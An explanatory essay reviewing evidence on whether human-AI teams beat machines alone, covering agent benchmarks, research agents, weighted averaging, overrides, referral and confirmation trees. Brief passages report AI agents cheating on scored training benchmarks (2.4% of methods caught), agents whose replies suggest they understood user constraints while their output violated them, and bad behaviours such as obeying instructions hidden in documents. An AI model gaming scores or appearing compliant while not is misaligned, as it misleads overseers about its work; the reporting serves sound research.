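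*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that lets the user edit the agent's plan before work starts and the agent ask for help later. Its developers tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require searching the web, reading files or writing code. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), Shao, Samuel and colleagues had agents and users share a workspace while they planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote the "related work" section of a research paper.

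The first two projects measured the share of tasks completed correctly:

| Experiment | Who played the human | Human involvement | Agent alone | Agent with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huq and colleagues | Three of the authors | 15.2% of steps | 48% | 95% |
| *Magentic-UI*, stronger adviser | The language model o4-mini | Agent asked for help in 4.3% of tasks | 30.3% | 42.6% |
| *Magentic-UI*, informed adviser | The language model GPT-4o, with notes on each task | Agent asked for help in 10% of tasks | 30.3% | 51.9% |

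The agent in all three rows ran on GPT-4o. The *Magentic-UI* figures for human involvement exclude the simulated user's initial advice on the plan.

Only the CowPilot test includes people working alone. They completed 89% of the tasks. The human-machine team did better than either the person or the machine alone, but it beat the person by only six percentage points. If all three authors tried every task both alone and with the agent, that is about five more successes in 81 attempts, which could be due to chance. The authors also knew their system well, and ordinary users might be slower to notice its mistakes.

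People took 1.1 steps per task with the agent and 9.9 without it. The difference overstates the work saved, because someone still had to watch the six steps the agent took. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, people took nearly half of the steps and the team completed 81% of the tasks, which is worse than they would have done without that agent.

Huq and colleagues report that people often stepped in when the agent was stuck repeating an invalid action or had clicked on something obviously wrong. Better agents may make fewer such mistakes, leaving less for people to correct. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested GPT-5 and the weaker Qwen2.5-VL on tasks in a code editor. Both models succeeded more often when a person could take over, but the weaker one gained more. On one level of the benchmark, Qwen's success rate rose from 6.7% to 66.7%. The comparison didn't include people working alone, so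 it doesn't show whether the agent contributed anything that the person couldn't have done.

A successor to CowPilot predicts when the user is likely to step in and asks for input only then. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original, although both used the same underlying agent. The ratings measure users' experience, and users may prefer a system that interrupts them less even if it completes no more tasks.

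### Simulated users and withheld information

The scored *Magentic-UI* tests used a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to act like a person, instead of real people. Simulated users make a test easy to repeat, but a gain from adding one may be unrelated to human judgement.

In the first version, the simulated user was a better model than the agent, and its advice raised the score from 30.3% to 42.6%. When o4-mini ran the whole system without a user, it scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate set of test questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but an organisation could probably have achieved the same gain by upgrading the agent.

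In the second version, the simulated user was the same model as the agent, but it had a human-written plan for solving each question, which the agent working alone never saw. The plans often contained the answer, so the developers tuned the simulated user's instructions to stop it from giving the answer away. They report that it revealed the answer in only 6% of tasks where the agent gave a final answer. But in 18% of tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user answered instead. These answers could account for up to 18 points of the 21.6-point gain. A fair baseline would also give the plan to the agent working alone. People score 92% on GAIA without an agent, so neither version comes close to synergy.

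*Magentic-UI* calls these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users also let mistakes pass. In a separate 12-person study of the system, one participant noticed that the agent was taking an aquarium's ticket prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway.

Shao and colleagues tested both simulated and real users. The simulated user was GPT-4o, given information that was hidden from the agent, such as preferences the agent could discover only by asking. Teams often ran out of steps before they finished, partly because agents ignored messages or repeated themselves. The researchers scored quality only for finished work, so their quality scores don't reflect these failures. The last two columns below count unfinished work as zero by multiplying the quality score by the share of tasks finished. The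 agent is GPT-4o in the best of the collaborative designs.

| Task | Finished: alone / with user | Quality of finished work: alone / with user | Quality with unfinished work as zero: alone | With user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 87% / 74% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% / 97% | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99% / 89% | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The researchers compared agents working with a user and agents working alone, using four models on three tasks. When only finished work was scored, the agent with a user did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. When unfinished work counted as zero, it did better in only five.

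In 150 sessions with 99 real users, every human-agent team finished its task. Users preferred the team's result to that of the agent alone in 86% of cases for trip planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

The agent working alone had only the user's opening request, though, while the agent in the team could learn as it worked that the user wanted a slower trip or a different kind of paper. Such preferences are part of the objective, so a matched comparison would give them to both systems. Because this one did not, the win rates reflect both what people told the agent about their preferences and the help they gave with the work. The extra information may be worth having, but a machine-only system could get some of it with a questionnaire.

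Shao and colleagues also report that 21% to 32% of users' actions were direct work on the task. Most of the users' actions were messages and other ways of coordinating with the agent. These percentages can't be compared with the 15.2% in CowPilot, which is people's share of all steps, including the agent's.

### Asking for help and using it

An agent that recognized when it was unsure could work alone most of the time and ask a person for help when needed, but current agents are poor at this. In *DeskCraft* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did worst on desktop tasks with underspecified goals, where they needed to ask the user for missing information. They could ask, but often acted on their first guess instead. They did best when the user gave a concrete correction, and less well when an interruption forced them to revise the plan. In *ProSoftArena*, agents that got help only on request gained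 little from having a person available, because they seldom asked.

Designers can instead set a rule for when the agent must ask for help. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent turned to a human expert after a fixed number of failures. On a hard task (crafting a stone pickaxe in a virtual world), waiting for three failures instead of one cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, but the success rate fell sharply if the agent waited any longer. On an easier task (crafting a wooden sword), the agent could fail five times before asking and still always succeed. So the right threshold depends on how hard the task is, which the designer may not know beforehand.

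Human help can also come at the wrong time. *HAS-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 coding and research tasks that it could attempt alone, and had the user volunteer relevant information at a fixed point. Average results improved, but results on some tasks got worse, which the failure analysis attributed to premature, redundant or distracting input.

Agents may not follow even well-timed instructions in the finished work. *RealCLI* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When an agent failed to respect a user's constraint, the violation usually appeared in the final product. Where the researchers could also check the conversation behind such a product, the agent had passed every communication check in 53.3% of cases. In those cases, a supervisor who read only the agent's replies would have thought it had understood, and would have had to test the product to discover the violation.

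### Information lost in conversation

In the agent experiments, people helped most when the machine was weak or lacked information. Adding a person can make the results worse when the machine already has everything it needs. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people answering benchmark questions alone, people answering them with a chatbot, and the chatbot answering the full question directly. In several cases, people with the chatbot did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than the chatbot alone.

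Much of a better model's advantage also disappeared when people consulted it. GPT-4o beat the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points when both received the questions directly. The gap was nine points when people used the models, and five when people had to answer by themselves first.

The same thing can happen when members of the public ask a chatbot about their symptoms. A written test case lists every relevant symptom, but a patient has to decide what to mention. Someone with a severe headache might not think to say that his neck is stiff, although the combination can point to meningitis. Suppose a chatbot names the right condition 90% of the time when it has all the important symptoms and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 100 patients:

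- **What the patient says.** 70 mention all the important symptoms and 30 leave something out.
- **What the chatbot suggests.** It names the right condition for 63 of the first group and 9 of the second, or 72 in total, usually among several possibilities.
- **What the patient concludes.** If patients pick the right condition from the chatbot's suggestions 60% of the time, 43 end up with the right answer.

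The chatbot scores 90% on the written cases, but only 43% of the patients who use it identify their condition. A better model would score higher on the written cases but would do little about patients leaving out symptoms or dismissing suggestions.

In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people who used symptom checkers or language models tended to rely on them to gather and analyse information, but put the information together and made the final decision themselves.

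However, a model given the full written case is not quite a fair machine-only baseline, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out the important symptoms, and no patient arrives with such a summary. The comparison shows how much accuracy is lost between the case and the decision, but not that patients could get the higher accuracy by leaving the decision to the chatbot, which would still depend on what they told it. A chatbot that asked better questions might recover part of the loss.

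### Research projects set by people

Two studies from 2026 gave research tasks to agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

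The agents surveyed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, all without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. On the personas question, the agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on one method after five. On the other question, it tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work, and did not change course in the remaining 110 hours.

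Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. But the reviewer listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A researcher who checked the work after five hours might have told the agent which fault mattered and made it try another method. The study can't show whether this would have worked, because no person guided the research in any condition. People intervened only to repair a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

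The evidence is also limited to two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

Anthropic's study gave the agents a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, such as lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, received a score and tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The researchers had chosen the benchmarks, and for each one they measured how much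 of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so uneven results lower it. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

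For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. (The team excluded the 2.4% of methods that it caught cheating.)

Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The researchers' lack of feedback may matter a great deal. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, a problem that a second attempt might have fixed. For lying under pressure, the best human idea and the best agent method both, at their core, trained the model to give the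 same honest answer with and without pressure, and differed mainly in their refinements.

The same model may have done better here because it received a score after every attempt and could use it to track its progress, while in the other study it had to judge the quality of its own research. The two studies also used different standards, since a method can raise a benchmark score without being original enough to publish.

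Chen and colleagues tested one limited form of human guidance. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, with everything else the same. Both groups did about equally well. The runs that started from the researchers' ideas count as hybrids, but nobody took part after they began, and the agents could drop the idea after giving it a fair try. Agents in both groups also read the same survey of earlier research. The result therefore suggests that it made little difference who chose the starting point, but it doesn't show whether human ideas are useful in general.

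Neither study included a matched condition in which a researcher guided the agent while it worked. Such a test would have to count the researcher's time. Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so to match spending, the machine-only system should get about 37 more hours of agent time for every hour of human guidance.

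## Dividing the work between person and machine

The agents in these studies got human help in different ways, from approval of each action to a single starting idea. The division of work can decide whether a hybrid beats the machine, even when the person and the machine stay the same. Four arrangements are common, and each has its own condition for success:

| Arrangement | Procedure | Beats the machine alone if |
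|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Both make independent estimates, and a formula combines them | The person's weight is above zero and below twice the best weight |
| Final say | The person sees the machine's answer and decides | The person corrects more of the machine's answers than they spoil |
| Referral | The machine decides most cases and passes on the rest | People do better than the machine on the cases it passes on |
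| Taking turns | One party searches, and the other continues from the result | The person's turn improves the result more than extra machine search at the same cost |

### Averaging

Averaging suits tasks with numerical answers, such as estimating how much water a main is losing. An engineer and a machine estimate independently, and a formula gives the engineer's estimate a weight w:

combined estimate = w × engineer's estimate + (1 − w) × machine's estimate

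The best weight depends on how large each party's errors are and on the error correlation. Let p be the standard deviation of the engineer's errors, m that of the machine's, and ρ the correlation between the two. Assume that neither party is too high or too low on average, since testers can subtract a constant bias. The variance of the combined error is then

V = w²p² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)ρpm

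The last term grows with the correlation, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. V is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

best w = (m² − ρpm) / (p² + m² − 2ρpm)

Suppose the engineer's errors are typically twice as large as the machine's, so m = 1 and p = 2. If the error correlation is 0.3, the best weight is (1 − 0.6)/(4 + 1 − 1.2) = 0.4/3.8, or about 0.11. The machine alone has an error variance of 1.

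| Error correlation | Best weight on the engineer | Variance at the best weight | Variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | No positive weight helps | 1.00 (engineer ignored) | 1.85 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the engineer's estimates improve the result if they get about a tenth of the weight, but equal weights make it much worse. The engineer deserves a positive weight only if the correlation is below m/p, which is 0.5 here. Above that, the engineer's estimate adds more error of its own than it cancels. (In theory, a slightly negative weight would then help, by moving the machine's estimate away from the engineer's. At 0.6 this would lower the variance only to 0.98.)

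V, the variance of the average, is symmetrical around the best weight for the engineer, and at a weight of zero it equals the machine's own variance. The average therefore beats the machine at any weight between zero and twice the best one, which at a correlation of 0.3 means up to 0.21. Equal weights beat the machine only if the best weight is above 0.25. At a correlation of 0.3, that happens only when the engineer's errors are less than about 46% larger than the machine's.

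The gain can also be too small to justify the expense. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight reduces the typical error by only 2%. Testers must estimate the correlation from past cases. If they measured 0.3 on 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.53, so they couldn't be sure that the engineer deserved any weight.

The Kickstarter tournament seems to have been such a case, since combining rankings with equal weights gave a worse result than the best model alone. If its scores are treated as ordinary correlations, the best model's and best investor's rankings correlated at about 0.58, and the investor's should have received roughly 5% of the weight. Better weighting would have avoided the loss but produced no noticeable gain.

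When a person and a machine give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, averaging them doesn't produce a decision, so a formula might instead follow whichever party is more confident. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found exact limits for this kind of rule, including an error correlation above which no such rule can beat the better party. But their formulas fail simple checks. For two people who answer by flipping separate coins, their formula for the accuracy of the best possible team gives 50% + 50% × ½ = 75%, although no rule for combining those answers could be more than 50% accurate.

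Another pair of formulas sets a minimum and a maximum for the team's gain. If the better party is right 99% of the time, and the two parties differ by one unit in how well their confidence separates correct answers from errors, the formulas give a minimum gain of 20 percentage points and a maximum of 8. The minimum exceeds the maximum, and both exceed the one point left to gain. Guo and colleagues report that their predictions closely matched team accuracy in image-labelling data, but that match doesn't resolve the contradiction. Shared errors reduce what a team can gain, as the variance formula shows, but this paper's threshold isn't a reliable basis for an organisation to decide whether to form a team.

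### Final say

When a person has the final say, the hybrid and the machine differ only in the cases where the person overrides it. So

hybrid's right answers = machine's right answers + mistakes corrected − right answers spoiled

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more detailed version of this condition. Unlike the limits for confidence rules, the condition holds up, because it follows from counting cases. On a yes-or-no question, it requires more than half of the person's overrides to be right.

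A person can settle most disagreements correctly and still fail this test. The lawyer correctly settled 70% of her disagreements with a strong program, but failed because she corrected 49 of its mistakes and changed 81 of its right answers to wrong ones.

*Over-reliance* means accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Someone who accepts every answer over-relies on the machine but scores the same as it does. Over-reliance can therefore make a hybrid score lower than the person would alone, but only under-reliance can make it score lower than the machine. This makes general advice risky. Telling people to be more sceptical should reduce over-reliance, but it may also lead them to reject more right answers.

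In seven clinical studies, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. Campagner and colleagues counted the cases where clinicians kept a wrong answer when the machine was right, and those where they gave up a right answer when the machine was wrong. The last two columns below, calculated from those counts, show how often each error occurred.

| Task | Clinician first | Machine | Final decision | Kept own wrong answer | Gave up own right answer |
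|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

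The final decisions beat both the clinician and the machine in the last three studies. In the other four, where the machine was better than the clinicians, the final decisions were better than the clinicians' first answers but worse than the machine's. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

The problem in these four studies was mainly that clinicians relied too little on the strong machines, not that they deferred too readily. They gave up right answers in only 9% to 15% of the cases where they could have, and lost much more by keeping wrong ones. On the knee scans, they switched to the right answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where the machine was right and they were wrong.

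The procedure may have contributed to this, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Clinicians who see the machine's answer first might instead accept it too readily. In the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies, which used real AI tools, clinicians changed about four in five of the wrong answers that the machine could have corrected. The other five studies used simulated machines, and clinicians may have found their advice less convincing, although two studies with real tools are too few to show this.

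The largest gain, on the spinal X-rays, is also the least certain, because it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. In 14 readings, the clinician's first answer and the machine's were both wrong, yet the clinician's final answer was right in ten of them. Those corrections may have come from looking at the image a second time, since the machine's wrong advice can't easily explain them. To separate the effect of a second look from that of the advice, the study would have needed a group that looked twice without a machine.

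### Limiting what people can override

If people reject too many of a machine's right answers, an organisation could restrict their overrides. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, compared free and restricted overrides in an experiment on lie detection. They collected 1,640 written statements about what people planned to do in the coming week. Some writers described a real plan, such as attending a brother's wedding, and others pretended that someone else's plan was their own. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the statements to tell real plans from false ones by the kinds of words used, then tested it on the rest.

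The researchers recruited 586 people to judge the test statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), with a bonus for each correct judgement. One group worked alone, with the slider starting in the middle. For the other two groups, the slider started at the program's estimate. One of these groups could move it anywhere, and the other could move it by at most 10 points. About three people in each group judged each statement, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

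| System | Overall accuracy | Lies detected | True statements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People with free override | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could freely override the program did no better than chance, which eliminated its advantage. They changed 114 of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 51 of its mistakes. They did worse than the program mostly because they believed liars, a tendency psychologists call *truth bias*. This bias made people better than the program at recognising true statements but much worse at detecting lies.

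The 10-point limit prevented most of the harm because it took away most of people's influence. They could reverse the program only when its estimate was already close to the dividing line. In those cases they spoiled 28 right answers and corrected 23 mistakes. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no sign that people used their remaining influence well.

The test was hard for people. They had no training, judged only five statements each, and knew nothing about the writers, so they couldn't tell whether a plan was out of character. A border officer who can ask questions might do better. Someone who considers a false accusation far worse than a missed lie might prefer the restricted hybrid to the program at its usual cut-off. But raising the cut-off would also make the program flag fewer truthful people, without the expense of paying human judges, so that person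 should first compare the hybrid with the program at a stricter cut-off.

### Referral

In a referral, people answer only the cases the machine passes on, so they need to outperform it only on those. Suppose the program in the brake-part case sorts 1,000 emails and would get 900 right by itself. It refers the 200 it is least certain about. It would have got 130 of these right, so it gets 770 of the other 800 right.

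| | Right among the 800 kept | Right among the 200 referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 770 | 130 | 900 |
| Program and stronger lawyers | 770 | 150 | 920 |
| Program and weaker lawyers | 770 | 120 | 890 |

The lawyers improve the result if they get more than 130 (65%) of the 200 emails right. Lawyers who are right 75% of the time on these emails therefore help, even though the program is right 90% of the time overall. If the program had picked the 200 emails at random, it would have got about 180 of them right, and the same lawyers would have lowered the total number correct to about 870. The gain depends on the lawyers' skill and on how well the program picks out the emails it is likely to get wrong.

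Referral also costs less than having a person check everything. At $3 an email, reading 200 emails costs $600, or $30 for each of the 20 additional right answers. Checking all 1,000 would cost $3,000.

But cases that are difficult for a machine may be just as difficult for people. Kleinberg and Verschuere looked at the statements their program was least certain about. On the 101 statements that it gave a 45% to 55% chance of being deceptive, the program was right 56% of the time, and people working alone were right 47% of the time. On the 180 statements between 40% and 60%, the figures were 62% and 53%. Referring those 180 to people would have lost about 16 right answers out of 325. These estimates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that referral would have helped. The best cases to refer are those where people have the largest advantage over the machine, which may not be those where the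 machine is least confident.

To decide which cases to refer to people, developers need records of how well both people and the machine do. Developers usually train a machine to handle every case and decide later which ones to refer, but the machine doesn't need to learn from cases it will never handle. In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) therefore use both kinds of record when they train the machine.

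Suppose a simple machine predicts the same repair time for every water main. Four repairs take 10 hours each and one takes 30. If the machine learns from all five by minimising squared error, it predicts the average, 14 hours. Even if an engineer then takes over the unusual repair, the machine's prediction is still four hours too high for each of the others. If the machine learns only from the four repairs it will handle, it predicts 10 hours, which is correct for all of them.

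De and colleagues apply this idea to *ridge regression*, a standard way of fitting a linear formula that penalises large weights. They choose the formula and the referred cases together, to minimise

people's error on the referred cases + the machine's error on the rest + the penalty

with a cap on how many cases people can take. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 cases out of 100. Their algorithm instead builds up the referred group one case at a time, and they prove a limit on how far its result can fall short of the best one. In tests on medical diagnosis and content moderation, it sent people the cases where the machine would have made the largest errors, and it outperformed several competing methods.

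The proof assumes that people's errors are small enough, and the penalty large enough, that giving people another case never increases the total, so it doesn't show that referral beats a machine working alone. An organisation would have to check this assumption first, and the lie-detection results show that it can be false.

### Sending disagreements to a second person

A system can also refer cases based on disagreement rather than the machine's confidence. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question independently. If their answers match, that answer stands. If they differ, a second person decides. The tree therefore overrides the machine only when both people give the opposite answer.

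Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give its accuracy when all errors are independent. If h is the accuracy of each person and a that of the machine,

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the machine are both right, both people are right, and the machine and the second person are right. It follows that the tree beats the machine if

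a/(1 − a) < [h/(1 − h)]²

For people who are right 70% of the time, the right-hand side is (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4, so the tree should beat any machine that is right less than about 84% of the time. That is a wide margin, but it disappears if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the machine is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and each person in 700. In the second column below, when the first person is wrong, anyone consulted later is also wrong 50% of the time instead of 30%, although their overall accuracy is still 70%.

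| Right out of 1,000 | Independent people | People who share more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 800 | 800 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 826 | 790 |
| Majority of three people | 784 | 743 |

When people make errors independently, the tree corrects 98 of the machine's mistakes and overturns 72 of its right answers. When people share more errors, it corrects 110 mistakes but overturns 120 right answers, because two people agree on a wrong answer more often.

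The second pattern appeared in real data. Berger and colleagues reconstructed what the tree would have decided in six existing datasets. Two contained dermatologists' diagnoses of skin cancer. In the other four, people recruited online had judged whether videos were fake, predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, or forecast political events. In all six, the tree beat the majority vote of three people by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers, but it did worse than the machine alone.

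It fell short even on the arrest predictions, where the machine was only slightly more accurate than the people. For the main results, the researchers had chosen the machine cut-off that made the tree most accurate, which favoured the tree. People agreed with each other, and with the machine, more often than their accuracy alone would explain, which left fewer mistakes for them to correct.

The tree is still useful where law or policy requires a person to approve every decision, because at least one person always agrees with the final answer. A clinic that already pays for three opinions could get better results with fewer. If an organisation is free to let the machine decide alone, the results on these six datasets don't support adding people.

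### Taking turns in a search

In a search, one party can look for a good solution and hand the result to the other to improve. Shortlists and the hybrid in Quantum Moves both work this way.

Whether a person's turn is worthwhile depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose a computer can generate and refine a random starting point for 10 cents and reaches the best solution 1% of the time. A player's starting point costs $5, including the player's time, and leads to the best solution 30% of the time. The player's attempt is 30 times as likely to succeed, but $5 also pays for 50 random attempts, which have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% chance of finding the solution at least once. If each random attempt succeeded only 0.5% of the time, 50 of them would have a 22% chance, and the player would be the better investment. In general, if a person's start succeeds with probability s, a machine's with probability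 q, and one human start costs as much as k machine starts, the person should go first if

s > 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

This assumes that picking out the best attempt costs nothing.

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, used a simulation to study whether the human or the machine should go first. Each makes a series of decisions that are either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). The next decision is adequate if a weighted average of the recent ones is at least 0.5. The human gives newer decisions more weight, while the machine weights them equally. If the last five decisions were 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the machine's average is 0.6, so its next decision is adequate. The human weights the same five from 1 for the oldest to 5 for the newest, for an average of 6/15 = 0.4, so the next decision is inadequate.

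Whoever goes second starts with some of the first party's decisions as its history. The machine tends to continue the pattern in that history, good or bad, whereas the human is quicker to change direction. Joint scores were highest when a human who had done well went first and the machine followed. When the human had done badly, a machine that ignored the history and decided at random did better than one that used it. Sen and Jakkaraju conclude that the common practice of having AI generate options for people to refine often puts the two in the wrong order.

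The simulation can't show that any of these teams beats a machine. The joint score is the average of the two parties' scores, so it can never exceed the better one, and the simulation never has one machine follow another. Part of the advantage of going first is also built into the model, because it identifies good humans by their high first-stage scores, which make up half of the joint result. Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that real AI systems don't work by averaging past decisions equally.

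The researchers also tested the idea by predicting how share prices would react to the announcements of 33,860 company mergers and takeovers. They trained their models on the earlier half of the deals and tested them on the later half. In the human-first version, an expert used theory to choose a few deal characteristics, and a program then worked out how to combine them. In the machine-first version, a program searched all seven available variables and every pairing of them, and an automatic filter took the place of a manager in keeping the most useful. Since no person chose anything in that version, it was really a machine-only system.

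Nine of the ten human-first models predicted better than the machine-first one, though only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant. But a simpler machine-only method, which predicted the past average for every deal, was more accurate than all of them. The machine-first model did 0.19% worse than this forecast and the human-first models did 0.17% worse on average, so the expert's choices only slightly reduced the shortfall.

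The later Quantum Moves test and Anthropic's study don't settle whether the order matters, or whether a person should take a turn at all, either, because neither showed a clear advantage for human starting points over the best machine-only search. To find out, testers would have to compare a person followed by a machine, a machine followed by a person, and a machine followed by a second machine, all with the same budget.

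## Finding out whether people add information

A person can rarely improve on a good machine without knowing something relevant that the machine lacks or misreads. An engineer may know that a crew dug up the road beside a leaking main last week, or a lawyer may see that a program has classified a joke as a report of a failure. Researchers can test whether people have such knowledge and whether they use it well.

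### The broken leg

Meehl's classic example is a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Suppose it gives each of 100 people a 90% chance of going. It predicts that they all will, and 90 of them do. The formula ignores broken legs because they are rare, but a psychologist who hears that one of the 100 has just broken his leg can safely predict that he will stay at home. Her exception raises the number of correct predictions from 90 to 91.

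But she may see other exceptions too. If she also predicts that nine people who seem tired or busy will stay at home, and only two do, she corrects two predictions and spoils seven. The total falls to 86, so she would have done better to ignore everything she knew, including the broken leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made this reply in their 1989 article *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. They wrote that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", as quoted on the website CogSci Summaries. Testers therefore have to count all of a person's exceptions, because people tend to remember the ones they got right and forget the rest.

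### The swap test

Comparing a person's accuracy with a machine's doesn't show whether the person knows anything extra. A doctor may notice an important symptom that the machine never sees, yet still do worse overall because she handles the other facts clumsily. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test that separates the two. It starts from the assumption that the person adds nothing:

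P(outcome | machine's inputs and person's answer) = P(outcome | machine's inputs)

In words, anyone who already has the machine's inputs learns nothing more about the outcome from the person's answer. The test then works like this:

1. Pair up cases that look the same to the machine, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Score the person's answers.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the person's two answers but leave the outcomes where they are.
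4. Score the answers again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times, and count how often the swapped answers score better than the originals. Settle ties with a coin toss.

If the person relied only on the machine's inputs, swapping her two answers in each pair should raise the score as often as it lowers it. If swapping nearly always lowers the score, she can tell apart cases for which the machine's inputs are identical.

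Suppose the lawyer in the brake-part case sorts 40 emails, paired so that the program gave both emails in each of the 20 pairs the same score. In 12 pairs, swapping her two answers wouldn't change how many are correct, because she gave both emails the same answer or both deserve the same answer. In each of the other eight, only one email is relevant and she marked only one as relevant. She picked the right one in seven of these pairs, so she sorted 14 of the 16 emails correctly. Randomly swapping her answers within pairs would leave about eight correct. Coin flips would pick the right email in at least seven of the eight pairs only 3.5% of the time, or 2% with ties settled as in step 5. She therefore probably knows something that the program's score doesn't reflect.

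This could be an extra fact, or she could be reading the same emails better than the program does. Testers can find out which by matching the pairs on all the program's inputs instead of on its score. If swapping still hurts, she must be using an extra fact.

Alur and colleagues used this stricter matching on 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital in that time. The machine was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse.

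The doctors were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with more than seven points was right 79% of the time. The doctors were also more cautious, sending home only about 1% of the patients who turned out to need care, while the rule would have sent home 27%. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only two, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The doctors must have been using something the score leaves out, perhaps including whether a patient took blood thinners.

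The result applies to every program limited to those nine facts, but it doesn't show that doctors should make the decision. A program that also had a list of each patient's medicines might capture much of what the doctors knew. Admission may also have affected the outcome, since only admitted patients could have an urgent procedure in hospital. This is less of a problem because a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back.

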